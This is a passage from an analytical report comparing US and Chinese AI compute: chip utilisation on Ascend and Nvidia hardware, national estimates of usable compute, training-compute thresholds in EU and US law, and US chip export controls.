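Huawei's own teams get much better results. *Pangu Ultra MoE* describes the training of a 718-billion-parameter model on about 6,000 Ascend chips. The team began with an MFU of 18.9 per cent on about 4,000 chips and raised it to 30.0 per cent. Total throughput rose from 610,000 to 1.46 million tokens per second. Throughput per chip rose about 1.6 times, consistent with the rise in MFU.

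The engineers reorganized communication so that less data crossed the slow links between servers, and overlapped the rest with computation. They recomputed only selected results, moved others temporarily to the host computer's memory, and shifted experts between chips to even out the work. To suit the model to the hardware, they simulated about 10,000 possible designs before training and chose one with wide layers, because Ascend chips are strong in arithmetic relative to their memory and communication speeds. A high MFU for such a model does not mean that a design developed on Nvidia chips would run equally well on Ascend.

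Sun and colleagues isolate the effect of software better, because they changed the training program while keeping the chips and the model nearly the same. On 64 Ascend 910C chips, a dense model reached an MFU of 35.7 per cent with Megatron and 48.0 per cent with their new program, HyperParallel-FSDP. Throughput rose by 34 per cent, and over 1,000 steps the two versions of the model learned at almost the same rate. Sun and colleagues ran each program only once.

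The larger experiment, with 384 chips, shows how much harder mixture-of-experts training remains. Computation took 65 per cent of the time and waiting for communication took 31 per cent. Even without any waiting, MFU would rise only from 19.1 to about 29 per cent. The rest of the loss occurs while the chips are computing, partly because of recomputation.

Other Chinese developers have trained large models on domestic hardware. CAICT reports that China Telecom developed a trillion-parameter model on a pool of 10,000 domestic chips in Shanghai, and that China Mobile trained a 200-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens with a domestic cluster of similar size. It gives no MFU for either and does not say how many of the chips were Ascends. Chen and colleagues trained a 671-billion-parameter model entirely on Ascend chips, but they started from DeepSeek-V3 and extended it to interpret images,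 using about 100 billion tokens. Such an extension takes a small fraction of the computation needed to train the original model.

Announcements that a model "runs on Huawei chips" often don't specify whether the chips were used for training or inference. Yu's study shows that DeepSeek-V4-Flash can answer requests on Ascend, but this is not evidence of which chips DeepSeek used to train it. The same distinction applies to the GLM models from Zhipu, another leading Chinese developer. In 2025, Bai and colleagues listed DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen series among the leading models trained from scratch on GPUs.

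### Low yields on Nvidia chips

CUDA does not guarantee a high MFU. The Information reported that xAI's MFU was 11 per cent on around 500,000 Nvidia chips, citing a person who had seen an internal memo. A researcher at a rival company called that appallingly low, but added that most of xAI's competitors struggled to exceed 40 per cent.

If all 500,000 chips had the peak speed of an H100, an MFU of 11 per cent would give xAI the equivalent of 55,000 H100s running at full speed. An MFU of 40 per cent would give it the equivalent of 200,000. To reach that level with MFU still at 11 per cent, xAI would have needed another 1.3 million chips.

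The 11 per cent may also include losses other than slow software. The Information explains that training comes in bursts, with quiet periods while researchers study the results and decide what to try next. Those idle hours belong to the occupied share, but the 11 per cent would already include some of them if the memo averaged over the whole fleet. The leaked figure came with no stated method, so it is unclear whether the memo did this.

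Even at 11 per cent utilisation, an H100 delivers 109 TFLOP/s, which is within the range that each of Huawei's Ascend chips delivered at 30 per cent in the Pangu run.

Beam's 21 per cent is better documented, and it shows that new Nvidia chips also bring software problems. When Reflection moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B300, it found an error in the latest version of FlashAttention that affected its model. After checking that quality did not suffer, it switched the model to a design that more kernels supported. Huawei did something similar for Pangu, although Reflection could choose among several existing kernels for most operations.

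### Could AI close the software gap?

CUDA's lead rests largely on years of work by specialists, and AI systems can now do some of that work. He et al. had AI coding agents write training programs from scratch, each for one combination of model and hardware. An agent first had to reproduce an established program's calculations bit for bit. It could then reorganize the code freely, as long as real training runs became faster and the model learned equally well. The agents could not edit the tests.

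The AI-written programs beat the established ones in all seven combinations. On H100s, their MFU was higher by a relative 5 to 9 per cent for dense models and 18 per cent for a mixture-of-experts model. On Ascend, it was 16 and 33 per cent higher for two small models. The agents overtook the human-written software after 3 to 5 rounds of changes on Ascend and roughly 12 to 20 on the H100, which suggests that Huawei's software had more room for improvement.

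He and colleagues tested one model, with a billion parameters, on both types of chip:

| Training software | H100 | Ascend 910 | Ascend ÷ H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 48.5% | 40.2% | 0.83 |
| AI-written | 50.8% | 46.4% | 0.91 |

In this test, AI removed about half of the MFU gap. The peak rating chosen for the Ascend chip affects the exact ratio but not how much the gap narrowed, because each chip has the same peak in both rows. American export policy is unlikely to stop Chinese developers from using the method. In a separate test of correctness, GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, was the agent for one of the Ascend programs, and its program reached an MFU of 24.9 per cent, compared with 23.0 for the original.

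Kernels are a harder test, because they determine how well a chip's circuits work together. The agents' matrix-multiplication kernels for the H100 roughly matched those in Nvidia's own library. For attention, their backward-pass kernel reached 45.7 per cent of peak, compared with 43.4 per cent for FlashAttention-3, but their forward-pass kernel was slightly slower. He and colleagues report results only for the H100. An agent writing for Ascend would have fewer examples and less documentation to learn from.

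The experiments were also small, with models of at most 16 billion parameters and Ascend tests of at most 32 chips. In the largest Ascend test, the AI-written program's advantage for the billion-parameter model was 10 per cent (37.0 against 33.6). The finished models were about equally good on average, but the one from that test scored more than 4 points lower on two of eight benchmarks. Training on thousands of chips brings failures and communication delays that rarely appear in tests this small. A better training program also cannot repair the device faults that Yu encountered inside Huawei's compiled kernels. Huawei would have to fix those faults or replace the kernels.

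A software gap that agents can narrow in days is unlikely to last as long as a gap in chip manufacturing. Coding agents are good at work like Yu's twelve patches, and their help matters most where a country uses many makes of chip, each with its own software stack. But American developers can use the same agents, as the gains on the H100 show. Better software also cannot make a chip exceed its rated peak. At an MFU of 50 per cent, an Ascend 910C would deliver at most 390 TFLOP/s, still less than the 473 that each of Reflection's B300s delivered at 21 per cent.

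## Estimating usable compute for the United States and China

Analysts can estimate a country's usable compute by counting its chips and subtracting the losses, or by adding up the work its AI systems do and calculating how many chips that work needs. For China, the two methods gave the same total in April 2026, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

### Working back from demand

Nick Corvino of ChinaTalk started with the work. Corvino estimated the compute needed for each use of AI in China, from chatbots and business software to video generation, recommendation feeds and surveillance. Together they came to 237,000 H100e running continuously for inference. Three more steps turn that figure into a national stock:

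> inference chips = 237,000 ÷ 0.55 = 431,000 H100e
>
> chips in service = 431,000 + 128,000 for training ≈ 558,000 H100e
>
> national stock = 558,000 ÷ 0.20 = 2.8 million H100e

The 55 per cent is the share of deployed inference chips that are processing requests at a given moment. The rest are idle overnight, waiting for data, or held ready for peaks in demand.

For training, Corvino began with DeepSeek's disclosure that its V3 model took 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, and raised this by half in case DeepSeek had understated it. Corvino then guessed how many runs of various sizes Chinese developers carry out, which gave 298 million H100e-hours a year. A training chip that works four months a year at 80 per cent use supplies 2,336 hours, so China would need about 128,000 such chips.

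The last step matters most. It uses Corvino's estimate that 20 per cent of the chips China has ever bought are in use at a given moment, which allows for chips in transit, newly installed or in reserve. If the share were 10 per cent, the stock would be 5.6 million H100e, and at 30 per cent it would be 1.9 million. Corvino says that each percentage point changes the result by roughly 186,000 H100e, but that is an average over the whole range. Raising the share from 10 to 11 per cent lowers the estimated stock by about 500,000, while raising it from 29 to 30 per cent lowers it by only 64,000.

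The calculation also seems to count some idle time twice. The 558,000 chips already include inference chips that are idle overnight and training chips that are unused for eight months of the year, and dividing by 20 per cent allows for those idle chips again. On average, only 237,000 H100e are running inference and 34,000 are training at any moment. Dividing the total of 271,000 by 20 per cent gives a stock of about 1.4 million H100e, half the published figure. The right figure is probably somewhat higher, because the 55 per cent also covers moments when a chip is waiting for data in the middle of a request and is not really idle.

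### Why the match with the chip count is weak evidence

ChinaTalk's count of chips also came to 2.8 million H100e. The two authors worked separately and compared results only after finishing, and ChinaTalk took the agreement as a sign that they might be roughly right. But Corvino's method gave a range of 1.9 to 5.6 million, and the chip count had a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. With ranges that wide, two central figures can match by luck. Corvino acknowledges that both estimates could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out.

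Corvino also assumed the 20 per cent rate, basing it on conversations and the range that others commonly propose. Some of them may have reached their figures by comparing China's AI workloads with an estimate of its chip stock. If so, the argument is circular, because dividing the workloads by their percentage returns the stock they started with. Only a rate based on measured idle time would make the demand estimate an independent check.

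The two totals don't cover the same chips either. The count of 2.8 million includes about 1 million H100e that Chinese companies rent abroad, whereas the 20 per cent refers to chips that China has purchased. Companies are unlikely to leave most of the chips they rent idle. Dividing the 558,000 H100e in service by the 1.8 million inside China gives a share in use of 31 per cent, slightly above the top of Corvino's range.

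Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's compute is a better example of a cross-check. OpenAI disclosed that it had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI converts to 1.74 million H100e. A second method, based on OpenAI's reported $16.3 billion of cloud computing spending that year and the market price of a chip-hour, gives 1.64 million. Neither method depends on a guess about idle chips. But for the end of 2024, the same methods gave 384,000 and 506,000 H100e, so even fairly independent estimates can differ by about a third.

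### Testing the demand estimate against tokens

Official token counts offer another test. To estimate business use, Corvino assumed that one H100e processes about 0.8 million tokens an hour. At that rate, 237,000 H100e would process 4.6 trillion tokens a day. The Fujian Provincial Government (2026) reports that China was processing 100 trillion a day by the end of 2025 and 140 trillion by March 2026.

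*2025年我国数据生产总量占全球超27%* (Liu, 2026) gives a total of about 21,100 trillion tokens for 2025. At Corvino's rate, that would have taken 3 million H100e running continuously all year, more than ChinaTalk's central estimate of all the compute China owned or rented.

The assumed rate is therefore probably much too low for the average token. To process 140 trillion tokens a day, each of the 237,000 H100e would have to handle about 6,800 tokens a second. A model with 20 billion active parameters needs about 40 billion operations per token, so each chip would have to deliver 270 trillion operations per second, or 14 per cent of the H100's 8-bit peak. That is plausible for reading long prompts, which is much faster than writing answers. Software can also reuse stored results for text it has already processed.

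Corvino's demand figure could therefore be about right despite the low rate, or it could be several times too small. To find out, analysts would need to know how large the models were and what share of the tokens came from prompts.

The token statistics are also hard to reconcile. Chinese officials described the growth from just over 1 trillion tokens a day to 100 trillion during 2025 as exponential. Steady exponential growth would total about 7,800 trillion for the year, little more than a third of the 21,100 trillion that Liu reports. Either most of the growth came early in the year or the two statistics cover different services.

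### Comparing official capacity with demand and chip counts

Replacing Corvino's 20 per cent with the official 71.4 per cent would reduce the estimate of China's stock to about 780,000 H100e. Official capacity was already 1.9 million H100e in March 2026, if operators reported dense 16-bit ratings.

Most of the conflict comes from definitions, because 71.4 per cent is the share of racks that are filled, not the share of chips in use. The demand estimate and the March capacity figure agree if 29 per cent of the chips are in use, which is within Corvino's range. The dates also differ, since the 71.4 per cent figure is for June and Corvino's article appeared in April.

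Differences in scope widen the gap. Official capacity covers only computing centres in China, but some of the work in Corvino's estimate runs on rented chips abroad, so chips in China may be doing less work than estimated. If Corvino's estimate of demand is too low, the gap is narrower. For 71.4 per cent of the March capacity to be in service, demand would have to be about 1.4 million H100e, nearly two and a half times Corvino's 558,000.

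Official capacity is more useful as a check on the chip count, because officials compile it from operators' reports rather than sales records. The official total for the end of 2025 is 1.6 million H100e at dense FP16, about 11 per cent below ChinaTalk's count of 1.8 million. Chips still waiting for installation could explain the difference. CGTN (2026) labels the next quarter's total as FP16, which supports using FP16 for the conversion.

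The official figures also differ. Internet Info Agency (2026) quotes Hu Jianbo, director of the National Institute of Data Development, as saying that capacity reached 2,400 EFLOPS at the end of June 2026. MIIT gave 2,185 EFLOPS for the same date. The difference is about 200,000 H100e, more than twice the capacity of Huawei's Horinger campus.

Epoch AI's ownership data show Chinese companies owning just over 5 per cent of the world's 20 million H100e, or about 1 million, excluding smuggled chips. Adding Epoch AI's median of 660,000 smuggled H100e and about 200,000 from the smaller Chinese makers in ChinaTalk's count gives another total for China of about 1.9 million. Its agreement with ChinaTalk's total adds little evidence, because ChinaTalk took its figures for legal Nvidia sales and for Huawei from Epoch AI.

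Local figures allow a rough check of the estimates for one site. Lian (2026) reports that Hohhot, the city that includes Horinger, has more than 125 EFLOPS of computing capacity, 96 per cent of it for AI. If these figures are for dense FP16, the AI capacity is about 121,000 H100e. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's campus there had 19,000 H100e at the end of 2025, 41,000 in May 2026 and 81,000 in August. These estimates are compatible with the city total, but the check could have revealed only a large error, such as an estimate for the campus that exceeded the total for the whole city.

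### A combined estimate for both countries

The comparison below is an original calculation covering the chips on each country's territory at the end of 2025. Neither country publishes national averages for the four shares, so the values are judgements based on individual companies, clusters and surveys. The first version applies the American shares to China, and the second discounts China's compute more heavily.

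| | United States | China, equal discounts | China, larger discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installed compute (million H100e) | 14.4 (12–17) | 1.8 (1.4–2.7) | 1.8 (1.4–2.7) |
| Powered share | 0.80 (0.60–0.90) | same as US | 0.80 (0.60–0.90) |
| Occupied share | 0.80 (0.60–0.95) | same as US | 0.50 (0.30–0.80) |
| Productive-time share | 0.90 (0.80–0.97) | same as US | 0.85 (0.70–0.97) |
| MFU | 0.30 (0.20–0.40) | same as US | 0.25 (0.15–0.35) |
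| Usable compute (H100e) | 2,490,000 | 311,000 | 153,000 |
| US ÷ China | | 8 | 16 |

American installed compute is 72 per cent of the 20 million H100e sold worldwide, a share taken from customs records. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives most of its estimates a range of about 1.5-fold in either direction. The range here is narrower because errors for different chips partly cancel when the estimates are added together. The Chinese range combines ChinaTalk's ranges for legal, smuggled and domestic chips, assuming their errors are independent.

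The powered share depends mainly on how long installation takes. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that, of the 20 million H100e sold, 16 million were running at the end of 2025 if installation took one quarter, and 12 million if it took two. The upper value of 0.90 allows for faster installation. CoreWeave, for example, said it cut its installation time from about three months to weeks during 2025. There is no clear reason to give China a lower powered share. Its stock is growing more slowly and its electricity is more plentiful, although some of its operators have less experience.

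China's occupied share has the widest range because the evidence conflicts. Many local centres are idle, but Tang Daosheng, who runs Tencent's cloud business, told China Securities Journal in June 2026 that the company had long been short of compute. Tencent's capital spending rose only 3 per cent in 2025, mainly because it could not buy enough GPUs. Cao Zhiguang, a manager at the computer maker Sugon, said that better scheduling had raised use across the National Supercomputing Internet from below 50 per cent to full load. Sugon helps run that network, and full load is an unlikely average for the whole country, so the upper value is 0.80.

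The MFU assumed for China is lower to account for problems with the software for Chinese chips, which Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes as bug-prone, poorly documented and unstable. But only about half of the compute in China comes from Chinese chips, and almost all the rest comes from Nvidia chips. If the Nvidia half reaches an MFU of 0.30 and the Chinese half reaches 0.20, the average is 0.25.

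If the same discount applies to both countries, the ratio of usable compute is 8 to 1, the same as for installed compute. Given the errors in the two installed totals, the ratio could be between about 5 to 1 and 11 to 1. Two other sources give ratios within that range. The customs records give 7 to 1, and the abstract of *Trends in AI Supercomputers* gives shares of 75 per cent for the United States and 15 per cent for China in March 2025, a ratio of 5 to 1.

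The larger discount doubles the ratio to 16 to 1, mostly because of idle chips. The lower occupied share multiplies the ratio by 1.6, the lower MFU by 1.2 and the lower productive-time share by 1.06. If all the errors are independent, the range is roughly 6 to 40.

Changing one input at a time shows where that uncertainty comes from:

| Input | Range tested | US ÷ China |
|---|---|---|
| China's occupied share | 0.80 to 0.30 | 10 to 27 |
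| China's MFU | 0.35 to 0.15 | 12 to 27 |
| US MFU | 0.20 to 0.40 | 11 to 22 |
| China's installed compute | 2.7 to 1.4 million | 11 to 21 |
| US occupied share | 0.60 to 0.95 | 12 to 19 |
| China's powered share | 0.90 to 0.60 | 14 to 22 |

China's occupied share contributes the most, and its true value could lie below the range. If Corvino's estimate of 271,000 H100e covered all the work running on China's 1.4 million powered H100e, the occupied share would be 19 per cent and the ratio would be 43 to 1. A share that low is hard to reconcile with the shortages at large Chinese companies, and the token counts suggest that Corvino may have underestimated demand.

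MFU is almost as uncertain, but some errors in estimating it affect both countries. If inference lowers the average MFU of every large fleet by a third, usable compute falls by a third in both countries and the ratio between them does not change. The ratio is therefore somewhat more reliable than either country's total.

### Adding rented chips

The comparison so far leaves out the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Most of these are recent Nvidia models in commercial data centres, and customers who pay for them have good reason to keep them in use. If the American shares apply, the 1.03 million H100e in ChinaTalk's central estimate deliver 177,000 H100e of usable compute, more than the 153,000 from all the chips inside China.

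Adding the two gives Chinese users 330,000 H100e and reduces the ratio from 16 to 1 to about 7.5 to 1. ChinaTalk's full range for rentals, 0.6 to 1.8 million H100e, gives ratios from 9.7 to 5.4. If some of the rented chips are in the United States, the ratio is lower still, because the American total includes them.

Counting compute by who uses it instead of where it is located therefore changes the result about as much as the whole discount for idle chips and weaker software. An analyst who applies a large discount to China but ignores rentals will overstate the American lead in the compute that each country's companies can use.

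### Matching the measure to the question

For the largest training run, the size of the best cluster matters more than any national ratio. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines whether it is technically plausible that the Chinese company Meituan trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic accelerators, as it claims. If the accelerators were Ascend 910Cs, the cluster would have had about 38,000 H100e, less than half the capacity of Horinger. China's national capacity would not rule out such a run, but it could not show whether the run took place.

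Research experiments depend on the compute available to AI developers, but much of a country's total serves other purposes. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million H100e at the end of 2025, or 20 to 30 per cent of the world's operating compute. Google and Meta owned about a third of the world's AI compute, but their leading AI laboratories probably used only about half of it. Recommendation feeds and cloud customers took much of the rest. For China, Corvino allowed 50 million H100e-hours a year for research outside full training runs, equivalent to only 5,700 H100e running continuously. The 50 million figure is a guess, and no Chinese developer's accounts support or contradict it.

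Past growth in official capacity is an uncertain guide to growth over the next year. MIIT's figures imply that China's capacity grew by 37 per cent in the first half of 2026, while Hu's figure implies 51 per cent. Chip production and construction are better guides to future capacity. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom shipped Google TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, more than ChinaTalk's count of all the chips in China. Epoch AI expects Huawei's output to fall to around 1 per cent of Nvidia's by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory.

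Demand can also grow much faster than the number of chips. Corvino calculated that a fivefold increase in inference during 2026 would require a Chinese stock of about 11 million H100e if the share in use stayed at 20 per cent, but official capacity had reached only 2.6 million by September. If demand did grow that fast, operators must have used idle chips, processed more tokens per chip or rented more compute abroad. Token counts therefore measure how much service a country delivers without showing how many chips it has added.

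| Question | Best measure | Why | Uses and limits of the other measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| How large a training run is possible? | Largest cluster | The chips in one run must exchange data constantly | Power and cooling show how many chips at the site can run. Official totals and national chip counts include chips too scattered to join. A finished model's size and training data show what its developer has achieved. |
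| How much inference can a country run? | Chip count by model | Separate sites can share the work, and analysts can allow for each chip's memory speed | Token counts show how much work the chips are doing. Official totals hide the mix of chips, power figures depend on their efficiency, and the largest cluster is only part of the supply. |
| How many research experiments can its developers run? | Chip count by user | Experiments can run on many clusters, but only on chips that developers control or rent | Power disclosed by a developer is a good check. Official totals include chips used for other work, the largest cluster omits smaller ones, and token counts miss experiments. |
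| How much will compute grow next year? | Expected chip supply and power at sites under construction | Growth depends on whichever is scarcer | Official totals and past chip counts give the starting point. One large cluster may not be typical, and token use can rise without new chips. |

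## What the gap means for compute thresholds

Lawmakers also have to choose a measure of compute when they set a compute threshold, which is the quantity of computation or chip performance at which a legal duty or restriction begins. Some thresholds apply to the operations used to train a model, some to the specifications of a single chip, and some to the total capacity of a machine, cluster or country. Only the training thresholds depend on how well the chips run.

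| Rule | What it counts | Limit | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Training operations | 10^25 | In force |
| California's SB 53 | Training operations | 10^26 | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | Training operations | 10^26 | Starts on 1 January 2027 |
| US chip export controls | Rated performance of one chip | Depends partly on the chip's size | In force |
| US definition of a supercomputer | Peak speed of one machine | 100 PFLOP/s at 64 bits | In force |
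| US "diffusion" rule | Chips exported to one country | About 50,000 H100s through 2027 | Withdrawn |

### Operations performed in training

Under the EU AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. The provider must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study by outside experts for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes these duties.

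California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The total includes any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Developers must publish a report on each new model, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

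New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition but does not take effect until 1 January 2027, the start date set by an amending bill (New York State Senate, 2026). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 and the amendments, which brought it closer to California's law, in March 2026, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports.

None of these laws depends on how many chips a developer owns. In its guidelines for providers, the European Commission (2025) gives a formula that starts with installed hardware but ends with work done:

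> training compute = number of chips × seconds of use × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilization

Ten thousand H100s, each with a 16-bit peak of 989 TFLOP/s, would reach the European threshold in just under 12 days if they ran at full speed:

> 10^25 ÷ (10,000 × 989 × 10^12) = 1.01 million seconds = 11.7 days

At realistic speeds they take much longer:

| Utilization | Days to 10^25 | Days to 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
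| 100% | 12 | 117 |
| 40% | 29 | 293 |
| 11% | 106 | 1,064 |

The legal duty begins at the same number of operations whatever the utilization, so a regulator who has a developer's logs can apply the threshold without estimating usable compute. Regulators need that estimate to predict which companies will cross the threshold. Suppose a company plans to train a model on 10,000 H100s for 90 days. At 40 per cent utilization, training would use 3.1 × 10^25 operations, three times the European threshold. At 11 per cent, the figure reported for xAI, it would use 8.5 × 10^24 and stay below the threshold.

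Low utilization matters less for very large fleets. If xAI's 500,000 chips had the H100's peak speed and all worked on one model at 11 per cent utilization, they would reach 10^26 operations in three weeks. Huawei trained Pangu Ultra MoE on roughly 6,000 Ascend chips, which have a much lower peak speed. At 30 per cent utilization, those chips would need five to eight months to reach even 10^25.

Developers need such forecasts too. SB 53 applies to a developer that has started training a model and intends to go past 10^26, and the EU AI Act gives a provider two weeks to notify the Commission after learning that a model will cross the threshold. The JRC's experts think that developers usually know whether a model will cross it one to three weeks before the main training run begins, because they have to plan for such a large expense. The experts suggest that the notification include the number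 and type of chips, the planned duration and the expected utilization.

### Which operations count

The Commission also accepts an estimate based on the model itself. For large dense models this is about six operations per parameter for each training token. Providers can use either method if they believe the result is accurate to within 30 per cent.

That margin is generous for a developer with good records, but using the wrong definition of utilization can cause a much larger error. The Commission's annex asks for the "average percentage of GPU utilisation" without defining it. Pre-training Reflection's Beam model, for example, took 3.3 × 10^24 operations, calculated from its active parameters and tokens. The formula based on hardware gives a similar figure, 3.6 × 10^24, with Reflection's own average utilization of 13.9 per cent of peak. With a monitoring tool's reading of 100 per cent,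 the same formula would give 2.6 × 10^25, well above the European threshold.

The method based on the model can also produce a large error if a developer counts every parameter. Beam has 501 billion parameters but uses only 23.4 billion for each token. A developer that used the total would report 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP, more than twenty times the true figure.

All operations count equally towards the threshold, whatever their precision. Running at 40 per cent of their 8-bit peak, 10,000 H100s would cross the European threshold in 15 days, compared with 29 days at the same share of their 16-bit peak. A developer that trained at 8 bits but entered the 16-bit peak in the formula would report only half of the true total. Recomputation, in which a chip repeats calculations to save memory, does not count. Including it for the 505-billion-parameter model that Sun and colleagues trained on Ascend chips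 would overstate the total by nearly a third and use up most of the Commission's margin.

The guidelines cover more than the main training run. If a developer generates 100 private samples of synthetic data and trains on the best 10, it has to count the computation for all 100. It can leave out evaluations, failed experiments and research that only informed its staff. A developer can therefore use a large number of chips all year without training a model that crosses the threshold.

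The JRC's experts recommend checking developers' reports by asking for both estimates and investigating large differences between them. Undeclared training runs are harder to find. They suggest that regulators could keep a database of large clusters, require cloud companies to identify major customers, protect whistleblowers and look for models that perform unusually well for their reported compute.

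A database of clusters would record installed compute, which sets an upper limit on the work a company can do. At an MFU of 50 per cent, a developer needs about 640 H100s to reach 10^25 FLOP in a year and 6,400 to reach 10^26. Regulators looking for undeclared runs could therefore safely ignore most smaller clusters, but they would still need to find out whether a company with several small clusters was combining them or renting more.

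### Does training compute still predict capability?

Even perfectly measured training compute may be a poor guide to what a model can do. The JRC's experts write that the link between pre-training compute and capability has weakened. Developers now also improve models by giving them more computing time before they answer, training them on data from other models, and training them on their own attempts at tasks. Frequent updates also make it harder to tell when a modified model has become a new one.

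Better algorithms add to the problem, because a model below the threshold today may match one that crossed it a few years ago. Distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's output, has a similar effect. The Commission lets providers leave the larger model's training compute out of the smaller model's total. New York's original law specifically covered distilled models, but MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final version does not.

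When a model can get better results by computing for longer before it answers, the compute available to run it matters as well as the compute used to train it. Two companies with the same model could get different results if only one had enough usable compute to let it work on each hard problem for hours. A threshold based on training compute would not distinguish between the two companies.

The JRC's experts still consider training compute the best available measure before a model's release. Developers can estimate it in advance, outsiders can check it at least partly, and it concentrates regulation on companies with large budgets. The experts recommend using a threshold to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models rather than to track a fixed level of capability. For that purpose, they advised the EU in 2025 to raise its threshold to 10^26 FLOP, because 10^25 would also catch older models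 that probably posed no systemic risk.

The growth of computing fleets supports that advice. Epoch AI attributes 1.74 million H100 equivalents to OpenAI at the end of 2025. If all of them could work on one model at 40 per cent model FLOP utilisation, they would reach 10^25 FLOP in four hours. A company with that much compute could cross the threshold with a model far from its best.

But if regulators want to catch every model with a given dangerous ability, better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold rather than raise it. The experts propose reviews twice a year, or a threshold that moves with the largest known training runs. EU regulators can designate a model as a systemic risk even if its training took fewer than 10^25 operations. California's Department of Technology must make its first annual recommendations on the state's definitions by 1 January 2027. It must consider whether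 developers can tell before training if the law will apply to them, and whether outsiders can verify the answer.

### Chip limits and the chips Nvidia built around them

Export controls use a computer's rated performance instead of the work it does, because an exporter has to know before a sale whether it needs a licence. Until 2006 the United States rated computers in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. Officials had to raise the limits repeatedly as ordinary computers reached them, and the formula worked poorly for machines built from many linked processors. Its replacement, Adjusted Peak Performance, adds up the 64-bit speeds of a computer's processors, weighted by processor type. A 64-bit measure suits scientific supercomputers, but AI chips do most of their calculations at 16 bits or fewer.

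The controls on AI chips therefore use a separate scale and apply to individual chips. The first version, from October 2022, covered chips that reached both of two limits. One was a score of 4,800, calculated by multiplying trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. Covington's *US Imposes Additional Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing* (2022) gives the other as a total transfer rate of 600 GB/s to and from other chips.

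A chip maker could therefore escape the controls by slowing only the links between chips. Nvidia's A100 exchanged data at 600 GB/s. AI Business' *Nvidia Offers Slower AI Chip to China Amid US Export Ban* reports that Nvidia cut this to 400 GB/s in the A800, a version for Chinese customers. The H800 was a similar version of the H100. The A800 and H800 kept the arithmetic speed of the original chips, so they count fully in a total of installed compute.

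The slower links reduced usable compute only for work in which chips exchange a lot of data. Suppose an A100 spends 10 per cent of each training step exchanging data with other chips in its server, and does no computation during those exchanges. On an A800 the exchanges take 50 per cent longer, so the whole step takes 5 per cent longer.

In October 2023 the US government closed this gap. The new rule, according to the National Law Review, no longer used link speed to identify restricted chips. It also replaced the old score, because companies had complained that the word "operations" had no consistent meaning in the industry. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) acknowledges the ambiguity and introduces total processing performance (TPP):

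> TPP = peak speed in trillions of operations per second × bits per operation
>
> performance density = TPP ÷ area of the processor in square millimetres

For the H100, TPP is 989.5 × 16 = 15,832. The result is the same at 8 bits, because the speed doubles and the bit length halves. TPP therefore avoids the confusion over precision that affects national totals, but not the confusion over sparsity. Tom's Hardware's *No, Nvidia Isn't Breaking GPU Sanctions Against China, Says Analyst* gives the H100 a TPP of 7,912, because it treats 989 as the sparse rating and halves it, when 989 is already the dense rating.

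The strictest controls cover chips with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more, and chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 5.92. Export Compliance Daily lists a second tier, which covers chips with a TPP of 2,400 to 4,800 and a density of at least 1.6, and chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Without the density limits, a company could divide a powerful design into several small chips, each below the TPP limit, and a customer could reconnect them.

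The A800 and H800 were now far too fast. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, fits just below the second tier. Its 8-bit speed is 296 trillion operations per second, and it uses the same 814-square-millimetre processor as the H100 with much of its arithmetic capacity disabled:

> TPP = 296 × 8 = 2,368 (limit: 2,400)
>
> performance density = 2,368 ÷ 814 = 2.9 (limit: 3.2)

The rule did not limit memory bandwidth, so the H20 could still outperform the H100 at some kinds of inference. In April 2025 Nvidia disclosed that the US government required a licence for the H20 and for other chips that matched its memory bandwidth or interconnect bandwidth.

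In January 2026 the government relaxed its policy on faster chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allows officials to consider sales to China case by case if a chip has a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. Before that, they had presumed that they would refuse. The table includes specifications from Introl's *BIS Reverses Course*:

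| Chip | TPP | Memory speed (TB/s) | Treatment of sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H800 | 15,832 | 3.35 | Allowed until late 2023 |
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 4.0 | Below the 2023 limits; licence needed since April 2025 |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4.8 | Case by case since January 2026 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,800 | 6.0 | Case by case since January 2026 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 8.0 | Presumption of refusal |

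The H200 has more than three times the TPP that triggered the strictest controls in 2023. But the new policy also caps sales of each product to China at half the number shipped to customers in the United States. With limits only on individual chips, a buyer can make up for slower chips by ordering more of them.

Exporters must also show that the sales will not delay American orders, and an independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment. These conditions still concern the ratings and numbers of chips, and do not require anyone to check how heavily the chips are used after delivery.

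A change in the limits does not immediately change a country's installed compute. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that officials approved licences for that number of Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, but the records carry the label "Approved, not shipped". If all of the chips were H200s and reached the mainland, they would increase the 1.8 million H100e that ChinaTalk counted there by about half.

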